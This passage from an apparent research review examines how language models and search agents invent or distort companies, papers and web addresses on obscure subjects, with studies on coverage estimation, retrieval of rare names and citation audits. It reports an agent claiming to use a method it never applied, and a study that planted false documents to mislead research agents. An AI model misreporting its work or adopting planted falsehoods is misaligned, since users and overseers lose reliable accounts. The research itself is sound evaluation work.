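*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the same estimator to sets of instructions for models and explicitly states this limit. Its estimates cover only what one sampling process has yet to produce. A stronger check is whether a second, different source keeps finding the same items. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends this check for lists of the criteria behind people's preferences.

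That work also gives a limit on how likely repeated draws are to miss an item. If an item has probability ε of appearing in each independent draw, the chance that all n draws miss it is at most e^(−εn). With 60 draws, an item that appears 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of being missed, while one that appears 0.5% of the time has a 74% chance. Repetition is therefore good evidence that no easily found items are missing, but poor evidence that no obscure ones are. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) makes the same point about asking a model to name mathematical theorems, where rare ones may not appear even after hundreds of requests.

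An agent may also say that it has used such a method when it hasn't. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of research tasks for AI systems, describes a run whose instructions called for capture-recapture based on the overlap between document collections. The system named the method but scaled up from small samples instead, and never used the document fingerprints that would have revealed the overlap. Having ordinary software calculate the estimate from the search logs would be safer.

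### Deciding when to stop

*Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery* (Qi, Qi and Wagh, 2026) describes the closest test to the distributor's problem. Its system searches the web for makers of semiconductor equipment. It records the companies, products, sectors and places mentioned on each page, then looks for gaps in those records and searches again to fill them. It is designed to stop when estimated coverage stays above 85% for two rounds, or when a round adds few new finds.

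After five rounds and 144 pages, the system had 115 company names. Only 19 of them were on a reference list of 195 known firms, so it had found 9.7% of the list. It estimated its coverage at 16.4%, which was too high but still low enough to justify more searching.

The details make the estimate less reassuring. It was based on 664 entities, most of which were products, sectors or places rather than companies, so an agent estimating how many hauliers are missing should count only hauliers. Of the 664, 587 had turned up once and 51 twice, which gives an estimated total of 4,042. But Qi and colleagues also report a 95% confidence interval of 469 to 1,035, which doesn't contain their estimate and starts below the number already found. Fitting a curve to the growth of the list gave a total of 1,136, which would put coverage at 58%. The system might therefore have found a sixth of the entities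 or more than half.

Stopping when new results become rare can end a search too early. The five rounds added 50, 21, 6, 8 and 30 companies. A rule that stopped after two rounds with fewer than ten new companies would have ended the search at 85, just before the system reached new directories and the total rose to 115. Those last 30 companies may not have been very useful, though, since none of them was on the reference list.

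Research agents normally go through long stretches without finding anything new. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents were relevant, so the researchers could tell what each search contributed. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of search steps (a search plus any pages opened after it) added no new evidence, depending on the agent.

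Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, yet about half or more of them never found a document containing the answer. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, typically made 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. Liu and colleagues estimate that stopping every run after 20 search steps would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. This is an upper bound because they assume that an agent forced to stop early would still give the same answer.

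An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that nothing is there. On 366 questions, some agents found a document containing the answer and others did not, although all used the same search engine and collection. The agents that missed it had searched with the wrong queries. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend changing the approach before giving up when an agent has found nothing useful for a while. For the distributor, that might mean searching in another language or checking the members of a different trade association.

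Each question in the test had a single answer, so an agent could stop once it had enough evidence. A list has no clear stopping point, because a late search may still find another haulier. A limit of 20 searches could therefore hurt the results of the distributor's request much more than it did those in the test.

Reviewers of medical research have a stricter standard for stopping early. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* asks reviewers to state what share of the relevant studies they aim to find and how confident they are that they have found it. With nine hauliers, an agent could rarely be very confident, because one match more or less changes the estimate so much. It could still report which sources it searched, how many firms it found in each and how many the sources had in common. It could also say that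 the overlap suggests about two more firms but can't rule out several others.

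## How far does web search help with obscure subjects?

Web search lets an agent answer many questions that its model can't answer from memory, but AI systems with search still do much worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones. When few pages mention a small haulier, the model had little to learn from and a search engine has little to find. With search, however, one page can be enough, because an agent that opens the firm's entry in a transport register can copy its name, town and licence number.

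Suppose the agent is looking for a page about Oskerra Reefer Lines. The search can fail in several ways.

| What goes wrong | What the agent sees | Error it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| No page about the firm exists | Pages about other hauliers | Fabrication or substitution |
| A page exists, but the search engine hasn't indexed it | Pages about other hauliers | Fabrication or substitution |
| The engine ranks the page 60th and the agent reads ten | Pages about other hauliers | Fabrication or substitution |
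| The page describes a firm with a similar name | A convincing page about the wrong firm | Substitution |
| The page is false | A convincing page with wrong details, or about a firm that never existed | Distortion or fabrication |

The agent can't easily tell whether a page is missing, unindexed or ranked too low, because the results look much the same in each case. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes an experiment with a search tool that can refuse to answer. The researchers deleted evidence from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For 8% to 24% of the affected queries, the deletion didn't change the top results, so the search had already been missing that evidence. One version of the tool uses the pattern of relevance scores to estimate whether a search has succeeded. The researchers set it to wrongly refuse at most 5% of answerable cases.

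### Evidence that search lowers error

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Salient Knowledge Pathways*, compared systems with and without retrieval on questions about pictures, such as pictures of a landmark or a species. All the systems used a seven-billion-parameter language model. On InfoSeek, a set of questions about specific entities, the two systems without retrieval got 11.2% and 13.7% right, while the five with retrieval got between 18.6% and 30.7%. The systems differed in other ways too, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap, but every system with retrieval beat every system without it on all five question sets.

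Retrieval can also lower accuracy when a question doesn't need it. On a set of questions that could mostly be answered from the picture alone, their own system got 80.4% right when it always retrieved text and 82.1% when it retrieved text for only a third of the questions.

These models are small by current standards, and the scores count all errors, not just invented names. The evidence is less encouraging for lists of names, since search hardly improved the lists of physicists that Espín-Noboa and Méndez requested. A list of 100 names may require dozens of pages, rather than the one page that can settle a single fact.

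Systems with search also did much worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt grouped the entities in another question set, ViQuAE, by monthly Wikipedia page views. Their system correctly answered 74.3% of questions about entities with more than 10,000 views, 65.8% for 1,000 to 10,000 views, 54.2% for 100 to 1,000 and 41.2% for fewer than 100. These figures come from a different set-up and aren't comparable with the main results. A rival system showed nearly the same drop.

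They blame the drop on gaps in the text collection, not on how their system searches it. A manual review of 1,200 failures partly supports this. The entity was absent from the collection in 26.0% of them, while the system missed an existing entry in 12.1% and found the right text but answered wrongly in 8.2%. Adding about 140 million passages and a lookup in Google's Knowledge Graph raised accuracy from 44.9% to 52.7% on the less popular entities, but only from 70.1% to 71.4% on the more popular ones.

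Poor coverage is therefore probably a large part of the problem, but not all of it. An entity with even 50 page views a month normally has an article. The system also has to recognise what is in the picture before it can search, which is surely harder for a village church than for the Eiffel Tower. The distributor's agent doesn't have to identify anything from a picture, so the size of the drop may not carry over to company research.

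### Why a search can miss a rare name

Traditional search matches words. BM25, a standard formula for this, gives each word in the query a weight of roughly

weight = ln(pages in the collection ÷ pages containing the word)

In a collection of a million pages, a word like "transport" that appears on 100,000 of them gets a weight of 2.3, while "Oskerra", which appears on three, gets 12.7. A page that contains "Oskerra" therefore easily outranks one that only discusses transport.

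Many newer systems use dense retrieval, which compares meanings instead of words. A neural network turns the query and each passage into vectors, and the system ranks passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's vector, d is the passage's, and a score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Comparing vectors can match "chilled haulage" with "refrigerated transport" although the phrases share no words. But a single vector summarises a whole passage, and a rare name may barely affect it. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, explains that these vectors often capture what kind of thing a query is about but don't distinguish similar entities of that kind. Two small hauliers with similar websites could have almost the same vector.

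*RPDR* (2026) reports that BM25 beat every dense retriever tested on questions about long-tail entities, while dense retrievers did better on more common ones. After extra training on suitable long-tail examples, the dense retriever in *RPDR* beat BM25 by 11.9% on PopQA's long-tail questions, measured by how often the right passage appeared in the first ten results. The survey therefore seems to go too far in treating the weakness as intrinsic to dense retrieval.

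Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured these blind spots for individual entities. They sampled Wikidata entities with English Wikipedia articles and used the opening paragraphs of linked articles as queries. The paragraph on Romanesque architecture, for example, should retrieve a Romanesque church. The church was ranked against 799 entities with no direct link to the query and counted as found if it placed in the top 50. An entity's score is the share of its queries that found it.

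Random ranking would score 50/800, or about 0.06. Contriever, an open dense retriever, averaged about 0.11, although other figures in the study imply about 0.23. The best of the eight retrievers, ReasonIR-8B, averaged about 0.5. Simple models could predict an entity's score from its vector alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78, so the misses followed a pattern.

Their repair method, ARGUS, uses these predictions to improve an index before anyone searches it:

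1. It finds the names in each document and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3.
2. It looks up each flagged name in Wikipedia with a keyword search.
3. It adds copies of the document to the index, each with the opening paragraph of a matching article attached. Alternatively, a language model inserts a few words of description after the name.

Attaching paragraphs raised the average ranking score on three benchmarks by 1.7 to 6.8 points out of 100. The gain depended on which names got extra text. With one retriever, the score on one benchmark rose from 21 to 36 when ARGUS chose the names, to 31 when every name got extra text, and to 23 when the names were chosen at random.

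ARGUS would do little for the distributor. Only the owner of an index can apply it, and a haulier without a Wikipedia article has no paragraph to attach. The keyword lookup might instead return an article about something with a similar name, giving the haulier's page the wrong description. The version that uses a language model checks for such mismatches, but the version that simply attaches paragraphs doesn't.

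Taghavi and colleagues also conclude that retrievers themselves perform worse on obscure subjects. But they didn't compare their scores with the subjects' popularity, so the evidence for this comes from comparisons like the one in *RPDR*.

The distributor's request is harder still because it describes firms without naming them. In *Needle in the Web*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested similar searches with 663 queries. For each query, they took three claims from a real article, replaced the names with words such as "someone" or "somewhere", and asked for a page that contained all three. Every query therefore had a matching page, but many of the six systems found one less than 35% of the time. Newer agents may well do better.

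### Why excluding a firm can bring it back

A search for "refrigerated-transport firms, excluding Brennik Cold Haulage" can return pages about Brennik because the query contains its name. Keyword search gives rare names the most weight, which helps it find obscure firms but makes this problem worse. If the distributor pastes all 22 known names into a query, pages about those firms may fill the top results.

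*ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well search systems handle queries that exclude something, such as a request for science-fiction films from 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. Each of its 3,452 queries was paired with a document the user wanted and one the query ruled out. Random ranking would put the wanted document higher half the time, and BM25 did so 53.5% of the time. Most neural retrievers trained on ordinary questions scored between 51% and 60%, and the best reached 68%. Training on 70,000 exclusion queries raised one model from 60% to 78%, still well below the human score of 100%.

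Researchers have since built retrievers for such queries. *CoDeR* (2026) adds a second score for whether a document fits the stated condition. This put fewer unwanted documents at the top of the results and largely preserved ordinary search quality. But its tests on public benchmarks used queries similar to those in its training data, and it may wrongly demote relevant documents when a user words an exclusion in an unfamiliar way. *E-SENS* (2026) lowers the scores of documents that match the excluded part of a query, without retraining the retriever.

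Search agents can make the same mistake when they write their own queries. In one case from *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of paper-search agents, the task was to find work on remote but not local replication. The agents used the excluded topic as a search term and found none of the eight target papers.

### Excluding in the query or filtering afterwards

It is usually safer to leave the known names out of the query and remove them from the results. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) argues that listing the candidates is the hard part of many web searches and filtering them is easy. Telling the model to avoid famous firms can also leave it with less reliable names.

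The filter should remove individual firms rather than whole pages. A trade association's member list might name all 31 hauliers in the country, including 22 that the agent was told to exclude. If the agent discards every page that mentions a known firm, it loses the nine new ones too. *CoDeR* and *E-SENS* both score whole documents, so they could push such a list down the results. It is better to extract all 31 names and have ordinary software delete the 22, including any former or trading names.

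Filtering afterwards does require more searching. If the agent reads ten results and all are about known firms, the filter leaves nothing. The agent has to read further down the results or change the query, for example by searching one town at a time.

Search engines that accept exact conditions can enforce an exclusion, but those conditions often match nothing. In the system described in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), between 36.8% and 53.7% of agents' searches had no exact match and fell back on ordinary ranked search. Removing the fallback cut accuracy by 6.4 points on one collection. If a fallback search ignores the exclusion, the known firms will reappear in the results, so the agent still needs to filter them out.

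### When the page itself is false

An agent can report a firm that doesn't exist by accurately copying a false page. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* by planting false documents among the sources available to research agents. Each document supported a particular false conclusion, in some cases that a nonexistent entity or method was real. They tested two open-source agent systems, each with three language models, on 100 research tasks.

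Agents adopted the false conclusion in none of the reports without a planted document, but in an average of 54.7% of reports with one. Planting two to five documents raised the average only slightly, to between 58.3% and 61.0%. The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered, but agents adopted the false conclusion more often when the documents looked like research papers (61.0% of reports) than when they looked like social-media posts (37.5%).

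Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, was also misled, at rates of 27% with one document and 54% with three. These figures don't measure how often agents are misled in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the documents to fit each task and made sure they were available.

A false page should be more dangerous when its subject is obscure, because fewer true pages exist to contradict it. Suppose each true page independently has a 20% chance of turning up and exposing the error. With 20 such pages, the chance that none does is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, but with two it is 64%. An invented firm has no true pages, so nothing may contradict a false directory entry for it.

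Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the number of true pages, so this remains an inference, but their results on timing give it some support. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the document before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they received it just before writing. Further research may have turned up contrary evidence in the first case, but agents may also give more weight to whatever they read last.

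Telling agents to verify their evidence helped, as did having a second agent check the finished report. In one of the open-source systems, the rate across models was 60% to 76% with neither defence, 37% to 57% with the instruction, 20% to 58% with the second agent and 15% to 62% with both. For one model, the rate was higher with both defences than with either alone, possibly because the second agent searched the same contaminated sources.

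The models could often recognise the false documents when they checked them separately. Five models with search, including the three used in the agents, had judged every planted document false, but the researchers had kept only documents that all five judged false. For the distributor, this suggests having the agent check each firm separately before adding it to the list.

### From few pages to an invented entity

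The argument that obscure subjects lead even agents with web search to invent entities has several steps, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models recall less about subjects that few pages mention | Measured, including by deleting documents from training text |
| Dense retrieval more often misses passages about rare entities | Measured on fixed text collections, but only inferred for commercial web search |
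| An agent that finds nothing supplies a name anyway | Inferred from tests in which models filled required fields without evidence |
| An agent is more likely to believe a false page when few true pages exist | Inferred, since the experiment varied only the false pages |
| Agents with search therefore invent more entities when the subject is obscure | Not measured directly in any of these experiments |

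The biggest weakness is what the agent does after a failed search. If the search misses a haulier's page and the agent leaves the row blank, the distributor's list is missing one real haulier. An invented haulier appears only if the agent fills the row anyway.

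## How often do AI systems cite works and pages that do not exist?

Measured rates of invented references range from zero to almost 100%, and the biggest factor is where the model gets the reference. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* tested models writing references from memory in April and July 2026. Depending on the model, between 10% and 98% of responses named a paper that could not be found. When models pick from papers listed in the prompt, they invent at most about 1% of their references, according to *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026). Rates for agents that search the web mostly fall in between.

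Invented references are the easiest fabrications to count because large indexes cover most real papers. No such index exists for small hauliers, so the evidence on references is more precise than any available on company lists.

### Well-known and little-known disorders

Few studies vary how obscure a subject is while keeping the rest of the request the same. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, did this with three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is the most widely known and studied, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance) least. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for a general review of each disorder and a specialised review of its digital treatments, each with at least 20 references. They then searched several databases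 for all 176 references. If those searches failed, they looked through the cited journal issue.

| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review | Invented, both reviews | Real references without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
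| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

(The study's abstract gives the last figure as 20 of 34, but its table and main text support 10.)

GPT-4o invented references nearly five times as often for the two less familiar disorders as for depression. But it invented a smaller share of references in the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder, which had the most obscure subject of the six reviews, than in the specialised review of binge eating. The body dysmorphic disorder review also had only 17 references, three short of the minimum, which may have reduced the number GPT-4o invented.

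The experiment's main weakness is having only one review in each cell. The significance tests treat every reference as independent, but a model that strays into a subtopic it knows badly may invent several in a row, so the tests overstate how certain the result is. The minimum of 20 references may also have mattered more for the obscure subjects. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. Some of the gap could therefore come from having to supply 20 references when few relevant papers exist, as well as from the model's weaker knowledge.

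Of the 33 invented references that included a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, 21 linked to real but unrelated articles.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *GhostCite*, collecting 331,809 references from 13 models, most of them released in 2025, across 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95% depending on the model. Averaged across models, it was 29% for computational linguistics and 80% for digital libraries. Fields differ in more than how well known they are, so this is weaker evidence about obscurity than the comparison of disorders. The share was also much higher for references dated 2025 (99%) than for those dated 2000 (about 28%). The models' training text can barely have covered 2025.

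A high fabrication rate in a niche subject doesn't by itself show that obscurity is the cause, because some models do as badly on mainstream topics. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that a GPT model fabricated 27% of its references and Grok 50% in neurocritical care, a small medical subspecialty. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, used 42 topics typical of first-year college essays and found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

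### Papers with few citations

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 were invented. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appear in training text, and extended the analysis in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025).

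Among the real papers, GPT-4.1's version matched the true record more closely when the paper had more citations. The correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and the similarity of the two texts was 0.75. Niimi puts the start of reliable recall at about 90 citations and near-perfect recall at about 1,250. Both thresholds are rough, because the first comes from a curve fitted to 81 references and the second is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster that GPT-4.1 recalled almost perfectly. GPT-4.1 also garbled the title and year of a paper with 19,612 citations.

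This correlation measures distortion, because it leaves out every invented reference. Niimi's evidence on invention is weaker. He scored each reference 2 if correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if invented, then split all 100 at the median citation count, 818. The average score was 1.245 in the upper half and 0.725 in the lower. But a paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so it will normally fall in the lower half whatever caused the model to invent it. The averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented references fell there. If all 17 did, leaving them out would shrink the gap between the averages from 0.52 to about 0.16.

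Niimi also found that GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors even for moderately cited papers, but rarely got co-authors and journals right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Its accuracy on the year was unrelated to the citation count.

*Biomedical Reference Generation* also reports frequent errors in co-authors, but a different pattern for other details. Among references to real papers with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97% and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had invented the others. Requiring a working identifier probably selects the papers that the models are most accurate about. Where the paper was real but no identifier led to it, the journal was right in 68% and the year in 65%.

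### Web addresses that lead nowhere

Search-based systems usually cite web addresses, which can also be invented. To check for this, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used software that requested each cited page. It counted an address as dead if the server didn't respond or returned an error, other than the error code that sites use to block automated visitors. The software then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. Rao and colleagues classed an address as hallucinated if it was dead and the archive had never saved the page.

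The two datasets contain more than 220,000 addresses, but the headline hallucination rate of 3% to 13% is based on about 23,000 of them. These came from ten systems whose output other researchers had collected by 2025. The table shows seven of the ten.

| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
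| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

Rao and colleagues report that the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems with search. This doesn't show that deep research agents are worse in general, because Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' addresses and so largely determined their combined rate. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

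A bigger problem for obscure subjects is that the archive doesn't save every page. A small haulier's website may go online, close three years later and never enter the archive. An agent that found it in an outdated search index would then appear to have invented it. In effect,

measured rate = invented share + (share of real pages now dead × share of those never archived)

Suppose an agent invents nothing, but 6% of the pages it cites have since vanished. If the archive missed 5% of the vanished pages, the measured fabrication rate is 0.3%. If it missed half of them because they were on small sites that few people visited, the rate is 3%. The agent would therefore appear to fabricate pages ten times as often on obscure subjects.

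Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, but they also acknowledge that gaps in the archive inflate the count of hallucinated addresses. When they rechecked a sample of ambiguous addresses with a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, which supports their decision not to count such addresses as dead. The recheck doesn't show how many of the dead, unarchived pages once existed, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

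Some of the inventions are nevertheless hard to doubt. Four OpenAI models with search cited about 109 dead addresses between them, and the archive had a copy of none. If these had been real pages and the archive had saved even half of such pages, the chance of finding no copies would be practically zero. Unless the software garbled the addresses when it extracted them, the models must have made most of them up. (An invented address can still accompany a real paper, in which case only the page is a fabrication.)

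The differences between academic fields are much weaker evidence of invention. They come from the other 168,000 addresses, which three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) produced when answering questions from 32 fields. The share of dead addresses ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's range was wider, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine, which is not an obscure field. These figures include every dead link, archived or not. Rao and colleagues also took the addresses from the search tools' lists of results, so the dead ones were probably mostly real pages that had disappeared. When the three models could test addresses with a checking tool, confirmed dead links fell below 1%.

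### What went wrong in agents' reports

Other studies of research agents describe invented sources without counting them separately. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave agents 100 tasks based on published literature surveys in July 2025 and checked whether each cited page supported the statement attached to it. The cited pages supported 79% of OpenAI Deep Research's cited statements and 73% of Gemini Deep Research's, but only 31% of those from OpenAI's o3 model with basic search tools. Some of the remaining statements cited real pages that didn't support them, and others cited pages that didn't exist.

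In one reported case of clear fabrication, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a page on the research network ResearchGate about counting bus passengers by camera, but no such page exists. In another case, a distortion rather than a fabrication, OpenAI Deep Research credited a real paper to a researcher named Kulkarni, who had published on the same subject but did not write that paper.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 agent reports into 14 types. The most common type, "strategic content fabrication", made up 19% of the failures, not 19% of reports or citations. It covers unsupported terms and methods as well as references. The word "strategic" implies intent, which can't be established from the finished reports.

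This kind of fabrication tended to occur alongside a failure to gather enough outside information. That gives some support to the idea that agents make things up when their searches find little, but it is only a correlation, and some systems may be bad at both searching and avoiding fabrication.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors can remove false references before they publish, but many get through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The software looked up each title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. After it removed non-scholarly sources and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and it searched for those on Google Scholar.

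Even after all this, some real works had no match. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't count every unmatched reference as invented. They used the unmatched rate before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess:

invented references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references

If the share of unmatched references rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, for example, the 0.4% excess would mean about 400 invented references in a month with 100,000 references. In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, or about 12,700 invented references in total.

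Their estimate for the whole of 2025 is 146,932, but the data end in August, and the estimate for the remaining months assumes that the trend continued. If the monthly number stayed at or above its August level, more than a third of the total is projected. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August figure, and they examined only a tenth of its recent papers, so they must have scaled up the count from that sample.

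The evidence for a rise in invented references is convincing. Unmatched rates were fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed in all four collections. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). The exact total is less certain, because the method assumes that ordinary errors and gaps in the indexes did not grow. Such errors are common. Xu and colleagues checked 2,530 suspicious references in conference papers by hand and found only 739 invalid. The total could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that other authors had copied could pass as real.

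These percentages are far below the rates for models writing from memory, largely because people still choose many of the references in a paper. Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes the invented ones easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues traced unmatched references from bioRxiv preprints to the journal versions and found that 85% were still there.

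### Famous names on papers nobody wrote

Zhao and colleagues also found that invented references tend to credit prominent scholars, but only among names that match a known author. Names on invented arXiv references were 22% less likely than those on real ones to match any known author. Those that did match belonged to scholars with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references.

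A model predicts each token from the ones before it, which can explain both findings. Suppose a leading researcher's name appears 500 times in the training text on a narrow topic, while 50 other researchers appear twice each. The model can easily reproduce the leading name but few of the others, so it writes either the famous name or an invented one and leaves out the obscure real ones. It then adds a title made of words common in the field and a journal that publishes such work. Each part is plausible given the others, but no paper combines them.

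Niimi gives an example from marketing in which GPT-4.1 attributed a paper to Chitturi and Raghunathan, two real researchers. The paper's title began with "RFM and CLV", as does the title of a real paper by other people. The cited journal was also real, but the article did not exist.

AI systems can also combine famous papers into one that does not exist. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". They had written two well-known papers with nearly identical titles, and other people had written surveys of the subject. Niimi compares this, though only as an analogy, to a type of memory network in which similar stored patterns merge into a mixture that matches none of them.

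Fabrication may not explain all of the bias towards prominent scholars. The real references in the affected papers also favoured well-known authors, probably because models suggested some of those references too. Still, a famous name is poor evidence that a reference is real. The distributor should be equally careful with an unfamiliar haulier that uses the name of a large logistics group, since the group may have no such subsidiary.

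### Models of 2026

Newer models invent fewer references from memory, but the improvement is uneven. *Biomedical Reference Generation* tested 26 models without web search, the newest from May 2026. It found that 35% of the responses from the five models first released in 2026 were fabricated, compared with 55% across all 26.

The best models of late 2026 do far better when citing statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests 33 models on Thai law and checks each section they cite against a collection of statutes. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without inventing any. Claude Fable 5.2 invented a single section in 4,940 citations, Gemini 4 Argon invented a single section in 3,692, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of its citations. Weaker models invented thousands, bringing the total for all 33 models to 19,815. Of these, 16,209 named a law that was not in the collection, and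 most of those came from two small open models in the Nemotron 3 Nano family.

Statutes, however, are easy to cite without inventing anything. Sections usually run in sequence, so if a law has 200 sections, a model that guesses any number from 1 to 200 may cite the wrong section, but it will still cite a real one. A guessed paper title or company name is less likely to match a real one. The near-zero rates therefore don't show that the same models would rarely invent obscure papers or hauliers.

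Giving a model the sources greatly reduces fabricated citations, even in somewhat older systems. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, models chose about ten references from a list of papers in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 cited something outside the list 0.09% of the time, and GPT-5 never did. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest rate, at 1.1%.

*Paper Pilot* (2026) reports a small direct comparison using three writing tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to cite sources but could draw on memory, 34 of its 135 citations (25%) were false. Seven had identifiers that did not exist, and the other 27 paired a real identifier with the wrong authors or year. When the software restricted GPT-5.2 and an older model to the evidence supplied, none of their 168 citations was false.

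## What goes wrong when agents look for little-known companies?

In the published test closest to the distributor's request, an agent asked about made-up companies returned details of real ones rather than inventing details. The test was small, and very few studies measure how often AI systems invent whole companies, partly because a company is much harder to check than a scholarly reference.

### Why companies are hard to identify

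Unlike a paper, which normally has one title, a company may trade under several names and share one of them with another firm. A registration number would identify the firm, but many records lack one. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) uses a database of 275,865 entries for suppliers that won public contracts in France between 2010 and 2020, and 26% of the entries have no valid number. For each of 266 companies with many entries, the researchers also picked a similarly named entry belonging to a different company. In 61 cases, that entry had exactly the same name as one of the first company's own entries.

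Related companies can also have names with nothing in common, such as HEICO Corp and its subsidiary Blue Aerospace LLC. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, collected links between parents and subsidiaries from US federal contract records, in which suppliers report their ultimate parent company. The best of five name-matching methods found half of the links when the two names shared a distinctive word, but 4.2% when they shared none.

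Those methods could only compare names. An agent can search for the link, but official sources may conflict about it. Gupta compared two official channels that publish the same registrations for 248 companies. In 18.5% of cases, the channels listed substantively different parent companies.

If a distributor excludes a logistics group from a search by name, an agent can still return one of the group's subsidiaries as a new find. Trading names can also make a real firm look invented. An agent that looks up the name on a haulier's lorries may find nothing in the company register, because the register lists only the legal name.

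A small firm's website may not show whether the firm meets the search criteria, even when the site opens. The labelling rules in *Benefit-Targeted Routing and Bounded Revision for LLM-Based Evidence Screening* (2026), which covers manufacturing suppliers, do not count an office in a US state as evidence that a firm makes anything there.

### Twenty-four companies that do not exist

AfriBizClaims, a test of company research by Gibba and colleagues, has 150 queries, 25 each for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal and Mozambique. 84 are requests for a list of companies, and 66 are questions about one named company, such as whether Safaricom is operating and where its head office is. The 66 include 24 with made-up names that matched no company in a web search. For these, the only correct response is to leave every field blank.

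On 3 November 2026, they ran three systems, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning turned off. The first used BM25 keyword search to find five passages in a stored collection of web pages. The second read the top five results of a live web search. In both, they told the model to cite a source for every value and to leave the field empty if it had no source.

The third system was Konexium V1, a research agent that had not yet launched. It plans its searches, uses several search engines and crawls company websites. It also has verification gates, which are checks a candidate company must pass before the agent reports it.

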